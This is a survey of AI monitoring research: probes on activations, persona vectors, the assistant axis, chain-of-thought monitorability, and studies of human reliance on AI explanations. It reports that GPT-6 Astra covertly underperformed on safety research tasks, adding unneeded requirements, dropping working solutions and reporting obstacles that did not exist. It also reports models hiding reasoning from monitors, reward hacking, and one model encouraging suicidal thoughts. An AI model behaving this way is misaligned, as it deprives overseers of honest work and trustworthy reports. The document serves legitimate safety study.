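Because harmful requests are rare, even an accurate probe produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million requests are harmful and the probe detects 90% of them. If it also raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other 999,900 requests, it produces 90 real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Only 90 of the 1,090 alerts, or 8%, are real. In general, with a detection rate d, a false-alarm rate a and a share p of harmful requests,

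P(harmful | alert) = d p / (d p + a (1 − p))

Even if the probe caught all 100 harmful requests, the share of alerts that are real would rise only to 9%. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise that share to 47%, but this is hard to achieve on requests as varied as the public's.

The usual solution is to run a second check, which takes more compute, on the alerts alone. Suppose a language model reads all 1,090 and confirms 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. That leaves 81 real alerts and 50 false ones, so a person reads 131 requests instead of a million, and 62% of them are harmful. But 19 harmful requests escape, including ten that never reached the second check because the probe missed them. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If homework for a security course sets off both of them, far more than 50 false alarms will get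 through.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect when users ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. This is difficult because people who defend computer systems ask similar questions. When choosing thresholds, the team weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, partly because real attacks are rare.

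They trained most of the probes only on short requests and conversations. They then tested them on prompts of mostly computer code, averaging over 900,000 tokens, with a harmful request at the beginning, at the end or before the last block of code. Other tests used conversations that became harmful over several turns. The table shows how often each monitor made a mistake.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks over several turns |
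|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens. If each token of a 100-token harmful request scores 4 and each token of ordinary code scores −1, a prompt containing the request and 900,000 tokens of code averages −0.999. An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others, but it still computes an average, so that much code can still outweigh the request.

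Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If a harmless passage has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring too high, a prompt with 10,000 such passages sets off a false alarm about 1% of the time, and a prompt with 900,000 does so 59% of the time. One probe of this type caught all of the long attacks but raised false alarms on 44% of ordinary long prompts. As a compromise, the rolling attention probe calculates a weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages, so a single odd token matters less.

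Training on long prompts also worked, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The team tried automating the search for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. After about 2,500 designs, it had closed roughly half the gap between the attention probe and the best possible performance. Choosing the best of 100 random starting points for each probe helped too, though much less than changing the design.

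Some probes missed fewer multi-turn attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash did, but all of those probes also raised false alarms on at least 70% of harmless conversations about security. A language model that reads the whole conversation can follow how the requests build on each other.

Combining a probe with a language model gave the best results. The probe has two thresholds. It clears requests that score below the lower one, raises an alert for those above the upper one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to the language model. When about 8% of requests went to Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either monitor alone, and a combination also beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. But the error bars overlap, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Extra checking is necessary in any case, because at the base rate in the example above, the rolling attention probe's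 0.7% false-alarm rate would produce about 7,000 false alerts for every 91 real ones.

Google has since put probes informed by this work into versions of Gemini that the public uses. The study covers only one type of misuse, and only in what users send. Monitoring the model's own character requires other directions in its activations.

### Persona vectors

In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are concept vectors for character traits such as a tendency to flatter. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure can compute one from nothing more than a description of the trait in words. The procedure collects answers from the model that show the trait and answers that don't, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

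v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

To monitor the trait, engineers calculate h · v / ‖v‖, which measures how far the model's activations h lie along this direction, v. Suppose a model has two activations, which average (3, 1) in flattering answers and (1, 1) in plain ones. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives v = (2, 0), so only the first activation affects the measurement.

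The shop might now fine-tune its chatbot, which means training it further on a small set of examples, such as especially warm replies to customers. On a fixed list of questions, the first activation averaged 1.2 before the fine-tuning and 2.2 afterwards, so the chatbot moved by 1 along the vector, half the distance between plain and flattering answers. The second activation changed more, from 5 to 3, but has no bearing on flattery. Engineers can make the same measurement after each turn of a long conversation to see whether the model's character is changing.

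*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues showed that the later stages of training can push a model along these directions, often in unexpected ways. The shop could also discover the flattery without a vector, by asking the chatbot the same questions before and after and comparing its answers. That comparison is better evidence, because the shop cares about flattery in the answers. However, the vector can score every conversation in use without anyone judging the answers. Like other probes, it covers only traits that somebody thought to describe.

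### The assistant axis

Lu and colleagues looked for one direction in a model's activations that would measure how far the model has moved from its usual character, whatever the new character is. They instructed each of three public models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and collected 1,200 answers per role. After discarding answers that were out of character, they averaged the activations for each role. They defined the direction, called the assistant axis, as the model's average activation when it answers normally minus the average over the roles it played fully.

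The axis closely resembles the direction along which the roles differ most. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants are at one end of that direction, and bards, ghosts and tricksters are at the other. The ordering of roles was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

To study drift, the team had other AI systems play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near their usual character when helping with coding or writing, but moved away from it when a user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature and awareness. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B drifted during a conversation with a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

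The measurements suggest that a model's position on the axis depends mostly on what the user has just written, and not on the gradual accumulation that the word "drift" implies. A statistical model given only the text of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the answer had moved from the previous one. Once somebody has measured enough conversations to train it, a program that reads only users' messages could therefore estimate much of what the axis measures. Companies without access to the activations could use such a program as a cheaper warning system.

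Lu and colleagues also tested whether distance from the usual character predicts harm. They generated 2,750 openings in which the model played some role, measured its position on the axis, and then followed each opening with 440 harmful questions. The correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position explained roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Models close to their usual character very rarely gave harmful answers. The axis is therefore more useful for deciding which conversations people can skip than for identifying the dangerous ones.

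The same measurement can trigger an automatic correction, which Lu and colleagues call activation capping. If the activations' position along the axis falls below a minimum τ, the system moves them back to it:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the system adds 2v. If the position is 6, it changes nothing. With the best settings, capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on requests that told the model to play a harmful character, without lowering scores in tests of general ability. The researchers picked those settings after trying many on these same tests, so the reduction may be somewhat smaller on new tests.

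### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many recent language models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer. A second model can read this text and flag signs of trouble. This is a black-box method, as the term is used here, because anyone with the text can apply it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for monitoring a model's chain of thought. Its roughly forty authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper gives two reasons to expect that the reasoning will reveal misbehaviour.

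One is that hard tasks force a model to write things down. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information about each token passes upwards through a fixed number of layers. A result from a high layer cannot return to a lower one unless the model writes it as a token and reads it back in. Any long enough chain of steps must therefore pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the most serious harms, such as sabotage that requires planning, to need chains this long, though they leave the question open.

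The other reason is that models often write out their reasoning even on tasks where they don't need to. Training usually rewards only the final answer, so it puts less pressure on the reasoning than on the answer to look harmless. Models that exploited flaws in their training have written phrases such as "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Reading the reasoning has also helped researchers notice broken tests and models that had detected they were being tested.

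OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much a model's reasoning adds to what a monitor can learn from actions and answers alone. It used 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some add a hint to a question and test whether a monitor can tell that the model used it. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether a monitor can tell which one the model followed. In a third kind, the monitor predicts a measurable outcome, such as whether the model cheats on a coding task. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only actions and answers.

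OpenAI's score, g-mean², multiplies the share of relevant cases that a monitor detects by the share of other cases that it does not flag. The probe in the base-rate example would score 0.9 × 0.999, or about 0.90, even though only 8% of its alerts would be correct. A high monitorability score therefore does not remove the need for a second check.

Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A small model reasoning at length could nearly match a larger one reasoning briefly and was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computation a monitorability tax. Asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint, also helped, but mainly when the monitor could read the reasoning behind the reply, since the reply itself revealed less.

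### Why the reasoning can be unfaithful

A written chain of thought may not be a faithful explanation, because the model can do part of its work in its activations and leave it out of the text. Korbak and colleagues warn that even on a hard task, the written part may look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden. They therefore treat harmless-looking reasoning as weak evidence of safety, especially on tasks that a model can do without writing anything.

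However, a monitor can work without a complete account of the model's reasoning, as long as the text reveals the one thing it is meant to detect. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore proposes two measures that any capable language model can easily apply: legibility, or whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, or whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer.

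Korbak and colleagues also argue that changes in training could destroy monitorability. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep a model's reasoning in readable English. Rewarding reasoning for looking good could teach the model to leave out what would look bad. Rewarding polished answers might have a similar but weaker effect, because the same weights produce both answers and reasoning. New architectures might let models reason at length without writing anything. Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model.

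OpenAI has adopted much of this advice. It says it aims to avoid strong training pressure on reasoning and will report monitorability for new reasoning models as long as this remains an important part of its safety strategy. Avoiding that pressure has proved difficult. The company accidentally graded the reasoning of some models during training, though it concluded that this was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

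### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the decline appeared in the company's standard evaluations. The Stack quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability" at most output lengths, so giving monitors more to read did not make up the difference.

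OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. The lower count may well reflect better behaviour, but if the monitors depend on the model's reasoning, Astra could also have received fewer flags because its reasoning reveals less.

Researchers at OpenAI later noticed Astra adding unnecessary requirements to safety research tasks, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes their report that most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and that the monitors did not flag them as misaligned. The team then gave Astra matched coding tasks with different descriptions. It met about 10% of the hidden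 requirements when the task was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities work. This purely behavioural test measured a problem that reading the reasoning had mostly missed. One of the researchers said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that Astra found the tasks suspicious but did not want to refuse them openly.

The decline will probably continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI studied two rough indicators of the decline, which were how well a model reasons without writing anything and how well it can control what it writes. Models that had become better at predicting text in their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning, and some changes of architecture improved it too. Reinforcement learning and training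 on text written by other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI's 2025 study had found that reinforcement learning at the scale then used did little harm to monitorability, but the study was based on two training runs and did not rule out harm at a larger scale.

Astra's architecture also caused a dispute. It uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before the model writes the next token. Fortune (2026) reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry standard. Both men had co-written the 2025 paper.

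OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that monitors reading both the model's reasoning and its actions could still detect particular attempts at sabotage or escape, though he doubts that this will last. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes monitoring as one of several layers of protection and says that it now covers every internal deployment in which models use tools.

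### Choosing between text and activations

Text monitors are easier to set up than probes because an engineer can tell a language model in a sentence what to look for, whereas a probe needs labelled examples. Engineers can easily collect examples of people asking for help with a cyberattack, but not of a model really planning sabotage. A probe trained on behaviour that researchers planted in a model may fail on behaviour that developed naturally. A text monitor can also point to the suspicious passage, which saves time for the person checking the alert. A probe gives a score without an explanation, so that person has to read the conversation.

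Activation monitors cost less to run than monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they do not depend on what the model writes. This second advantage will grow if models do more of their reasoning in activations and less in text. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI is looking into activation monitoring for this reason. Deliberate attempts to evade monitors sometimes succeed against both types, as Kramár and colleagues found for activation probes and OpenAI found for monitors that read reasoning.

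Google DeepMind tested activation probes on harmful requests from users, while OpenAI tested text monitors on models' behaviour, so neither study shows which would better catch a misbehaving model. OpenAI suggests running activation monitors through its evaluations, which would allow a direct comparison. Korbak and colleagues propose using one kind of monitor to check the other, by testing whether white-box methods also pick out the words that a text monitor flags as important. If they don't, what the model writes may not match what it computes.

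## Whether explanations improve decisions made by people and AI together

When an AI monitor raises an alert, or software suggests a diagnosis to a doctor or predicts to a judge that a defendant will reoffend, a person makes the final decision and has to judge whether to believe the AI. Designers often add an explanation, such as highlighted words or the weights of the main features, hoping it will help people tell good advice from bad. Researchers test this by comparing people who receive explanations with people who receive only the advice, sometimes along with the AI's confidence in it.

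### When a team is more accurate than its AI

Suppose a task has two possible answers and the AI is right with probability p. The person accepts right advice at a rate a and rejects wrong advice at a rate r. If her reliance were perfectly appropriate, both rates would be 1. Every decision has one of four outcomes, with these probabilities:

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | right answer, pa | wrong answer, (1 − p)(1 − r) |
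| Person rejects | wrong answer, p(1 − a) | right answer, (1 − p)r |

The team's accuracy is therefore pa + (1 − p)r, and the team beats the AI if this is greater than p. Subtracting pa from both sides gives (1 − p)r > p(1 − a), and dividing by (1 − p)(1 − a) gives

r / (1 − a) > p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.8 and a = 0.9, the right-hand side is 4, so r must exceed 0.4. In 100 cases, the AI is right in 80, and the person gets 8 of these wrong by rejecting good advice. For the team to beat the AI working alone, she must catch more than 8 of the AI's 20 mistakes. In general, more than half of her rejections must be right. Complementary performance also requires the team to beat the person working alone.

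An explanation can make a team more accurate and still fail this test. Suppose the person catches only 30% of the AI's mistakes, so the team is right 78% of the time. Suppose explanations then lead her to accept half of the correct advice and half of the incorrect advice she would otherwise have rejected. Now a is 0.95 and r is 0.15, and the team's accuracy rises to 79%, which is still below the 80% the AI achieves alone. Both rejection rates have halved, so the ratio on the left is still 3.

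If she had initially caught half of the mistakes, the team would have been right 82% of the time, and the same explanations would have lowered this to 81%. Explanations that increase acceptance indiscriminately only move the team's accuracy towards the AI's. To raise the ratio, they have to make her accept a larger share of the good advice she would have rejected than of the bad.

The test is harder when there are more than two possible answers, because a person can reject wrong advice and still choose another wrong answer. If the person finds the right answer with probability q after rejecting wrong advice, r becomes qr in the formula.

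The rates a and r depend on whether the advice in each case turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) distinguishes this outcome-graded reliance from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether accepting the advice was a good policy. For example, a person who follows a highly accurate AI on a case she cannot judge has acted sensibly even if the AI is wrong this time.

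Many early studies compared teams only with unaided people, so they could not show whether the teams outperformed the AI alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight studies in which explanations improved the team's results, but in all eight the AI alone would have done better. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

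### People who saw the model's weights corrected fewer large mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested transparency in four experiments with 3,800 lay participants. The participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, used a linear model to help them estimate what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its prediction. The model used either two features of each apartment (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions of the model made the same predictions in nearly every case, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

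In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned their actual prices. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. A fifth group worked without a model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, however, they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-feature black box. Everyone who had a model did better than the group without one but worse than the model itself, so most people would have done better by adjusting its predictions less.

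The researchers invented the last apartment, so it had no true price. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see this weight corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how far they moved from the prediction, perhaps because that apartment was less unusual.

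The second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results. In the third, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw any model. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, a common measure of reliance for numerical answers:

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, m is the model's prediction and u₂ is the final estimate. Someone who moves from $1.0 million to $1.1 million after seeing a prediction of $1.4 million gives the advice a weight of 0.25. People gave about the same weight to the transparent two-feature model as to the eight-feature black box. This time, people who saw the model's weights corrected its large mistakes as well as everyone else did.

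Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment, and that making an estimate first had forced them to look at it. In the fourth experiment, they warned half of 800 people whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the model's weights again corrected the model less than people who didn't, but there was no significant difference between the groups when they were warned. Nobody in this experiment had to guess the model's prediction, so sticking to such a guess cannot fully explain the earlier results.

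The warning did not require any understanding of the model. A program that detects unusual inputs could provide it, and asking people for their own estimate first is even simpler. But transparency did help the researchers, who knew which apartments to invent because they could see that the model put a high price on bathrooms. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma rule in a similar way, by looking through a whole model for faults. Seeing the weights can hinder someone with the different job of pricing one apartment at a time.

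### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Bansal and colleagues gave explanations a better chance to help by choosing tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law questions. About 100 people took part in each condition. They learned the correct answer after every item and received a bonus for accuracy. On the reviews, they could not earn the largest bonuses by simply following the AI.

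One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The rest also saw explanations. For reviews, these were highlighted words or phrases, chosen either by a feature attribution method or by one of the researchers. For the law questions, a researcher wrote short arguments using a preparation book. Some explanations supported only the AI's answer, while others also supported the second most likely one.

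On all three tasks, every group with AI help was more accurate than either the AI alone or people alone. For the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time without help, 89% when they saw the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer. No type of explanation, including those the researchers wrote themselves, was significantly better than confidence alone on any task.

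Two effects roughly cancelled out in the overall figures. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its answers more often whether or not they were right, as described above. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

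The researchers also tried showing arguments for both answers only when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those questions, as intended, but the people and AI together were no more accurate. Doubting the AI helps only if the person can find the right answer without it, and this design doesn't address mistakes the AI makes with high confidence.

### Two meta-analyses

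Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They call a positive result on this second comparison synergy, another name for complementary performance.

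Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either comparison, and neither did showing its confidence. It mattered much more who was better at the task. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI was better, the combination fell short of it (g = −0.54). One earlier study in the collection shows both patterns with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks:

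| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In both tasks, people could improve on the AI only if they were at least 2.7 times as likely to reject its advice when it was wrong as when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which would explain why people improved on the AI with the birds but not with the reviews.

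Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that researchers should probably pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work. This is reasonable advice about typical explanations, but the finding behind it is not strong evidence that every kind is useless. The average effect could be near zero because some explanations help and others do harm. The analysis also compares experiments that differ in many other ways, so a study like Bansal and colleagues', which randomly assigned whether people saw explanations, is a better test of any particular kind.

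In October 2026, the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most studies didn't measure how well the AI did alone.

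This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but the paper reports no such association for synergy. Explanations would produce this pattern if they simply made people accept more advice from a more accurate AI, though the pattern does not prove that they did. The comparison was exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for making multiple comparisons. They checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

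### Whether checking is worth the effort

People may still be able to use explanations despite these results. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against its benefits. They can solve the task themselves, check the AI's answer or accept it without checking. If reading an explanation takes as much effort as solving the task, the explanation doesn't change what they do. Vasconcelos argues that earlier experiments mostly tested explanations of this kind. Explanations should reduce overreliance (accepting wrong advice) when they make the effort of checking small compared with what people stand to gain.

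Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put part of this argument into a formula. A right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving the task takes effort worth λ. Suppose the AI is right with probability P_AI and the person with probability P_H if she solves the task herself. Accepting the advice is worth P_AI γ − (1 − P_AI)β on average, and solving the task is worth P_H γ − (1 − P_H)β − λ. It therefore pays to accept the advice if

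P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose the reward and the penalty are both 5 pence and the effort is worth 1 penny. The last term is then 0.1, so someone who would be right 90% of the time does best to accept advice that is right 82% of the time. She makes no error of reasoning in relying on an AI that is less accurate than she is. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid their participants a flat fee, so the participants had no reason beyond personal interest to work hard at catching the model's mistakes.

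An explanation could reduce λ, but an employer can also change the rewards. Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to label 30 distorted photographs within five minutes. Some earned a bonus for labeling a photograph correctly themselves, only when the AI's confidence was low. These people accepted wrong advice less often, and the person and AI together became more accurate. A fixed bonus on every photograph worked less well because some people tried to earn the bonus rather than give the best answer. The successful scheme needed only a usable confidence score, not explanations.

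### Explanations that let people verify the answer

Fok makes a stronger claim than Vasconcelos, arguing that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. If an AI says that 8,633 is not a prime number, the explanation "it equals 89 × 97" lets anyone check the answer in a minute. But when an AI predicts that a patient will return to hospital within a month and lists age and past admissions as the main reasons, the doctor learns what influenced the prediction and still can't tell whether it is right. Fok thinks that most tasks are like the second example and that no method of explanation will make their answers easy to verify.

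This helps explain why highlighted words helped Bansal and colleagues' participants so little. A person has to read a review to check whether it is positive, even when words are highlighted. Some participants used the highlights to read faster. Few said they used explanations to check the AI's reasoning, and almost none did on the law questions, where checking took more work.

Fok's argument also implies that a verifiable explanation can help without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. The factors 89 and 97 prove the answer even if the model found it in some other way. An explanation of how the model works can also help by revealing that the model has no good basis for its advice. A doctor who learns that a detector responded to a letter in the corner of an X-ray can disregard the result without knowing whether the patient is ill. This works only if the explanation is faithful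 and the doctor notices the problem. Adebayo and colleagues found that users often don't notice such a problem unless they already suspect it.

### Experiments with and without feedback

People may also need practice before they can use an explanation. If they are told the right answer after every case, they can learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that participants usually did not have this opportunity. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback. Only ten of the papers included feedback, and only three of those looked at how people's use of the AI changed from case to case.

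Berger and colleagues then estimated synergy separately for studies with and without feedback. Under their statistical model, each interval in the table has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Conditions | Results | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanations, no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The difference between the two rows was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues take these results as a sign that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

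They also acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The table therefore compares different experiments, which also differ in their tasks, participants and AI accuracy. For instance, researchers who provide feedback might also tend to choose tasks that suit teamwork, which would make their results look better even if the feedback did nothing.

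Bansal and colleagues' experiment shows how this could happen. It combined explanations with feedback, and its teams did better than either the AI or the people alone. But the AI was about as accurate as the participants, and the teams did just as well when they saw only its confidence, so neither the explanations nor the feedback necessarily caused their success. Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time, and the direction of the result stayed the same. Several features acting together, or features that nobody recorded, could still explain it. The first row has 24 results, so a few unusual experiments could also strongly affect it.

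A direct test would randomly assign people to four groups: explanations and feedback, explanations alone, feedback alone, and neither. Researchers could check whether explanations raise r / (1 − a) more in people who also get feedback, and whether the difference grows with practice. They would need a further test without the AI to measure any lasting gain in people's own skill.

Even if the effect is causal, it will be hard to use in jobs such as lending, where staff learn the right answers late or never. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback makes learning harder. An organisation could instead train staff on old cases with known outcomes, as long as new cases resemble them.

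### Language models that explain and cite sources

A language model usually gives reasons for its answer without being asked. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, call these reasons explanations but do not assume that they describe how the model reached the answer. After watching 16 people use ChatGPT, the researchers ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. They prepared Theta's answers in advance, varying whether each answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it had links to sources.

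Explanations made people more likely to rely on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but reduced reliance on wrong ones. In the terms used above, explanations raised a but lowered r, while sources raised both, and therefore also r / (1 − a). The effect of sources supports Fok's view, because a link gives people something they can check. Sources are also a black-box aid, so they don't require access to the model's internals.

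People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. This result is weaker because the contradictions arose naturally, in only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers, and those three questions may have differed in other ways. It still suggests that unfaithful explanations can be modestly useful, because a reader can notice when two statements contradict each other even if neither describes what the model computed.

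### Breaking the advice into parts

Some systems combine several kinds of information into one recommendation, and designers could show people what each kind suggests. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues tested this in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) with 240 people who judged the prices of used cars. The AI assessed each car from its photographs and from its specifications, then gave combined advice. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two separate assessments. Half of each group also received explanations in words.

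The researchers chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. When people saw that the assessments agreed, they accepted the advice more often but became no better at telling right advice from wrong. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change their decisions. Explanations made decisions more accurate, but again because people accepted more of the advice in general. When 75% of the advice is right, accepting more of it will usually improve accuracy even if a person can't tell which advice is wrong.

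In ordinary use, disagreement between two assessments may well mean that a case is difficult. Mishra and colleagues deliberately removed this connection to measure the effect of visible agreement by itself, so it would be unfair to call their participants irrational for trusting agreement. Participants also ignored disagreement, which is more worrying because disagreement might be the more useful signal in a real system.

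### Expert players who choose when to delegate

People sometimes have to decide whether to let an AI act before they know what it will do. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, studied this decision, which they call delegation, at two trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents built on language models. On some questions, an AI teammate could answer for the whole team, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could mute the AI to stop it from answering.

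The best predictor of whether a team muted an AI teammate was how accurate the AI had recently been. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on. They captured 79% of the gain available to someone who knew all the questions and answers in advance, although 73% of their muting decisions came too late. They did this by watching the AI's results, without needing an explanation of how it worked.

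On other questions, the players first agreed on an answer and then saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation. The final answers were more accurate than those of either the people or the AI alone. In 3.9% of cases, a team missed a correct AI suggestion after starting with a wrong answer, and in 1.7% it gave up a right answer for a wrong one. As with the used cars, people were persuaded by misleading agreement. Teams did much worse when one of the AI teammates agreed with their wrong answer, failing to switch to the right one 64.5% of the time.

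When people and the AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's confidence score was hardly better than guessing. Bansal and colleagues had adjusted the AI's confidence scores on the reviews to match how often it was right, so the scores were a stronger alternative to explanations than many real systems would offer.

Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were associated with players abandoning wrong answers 12% more often. Players can easily verify such explanations by comparing them with the clue and with what they already know. But the explanations were not assigned at random. The agents wrote their own, and agents that cited clues may also have been better at answering. The setting also favoured teamwork, because the organisers wanted questions on which people and AI could make up for each other's weaknesses.

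### Lay participants, experts and artificial tasks

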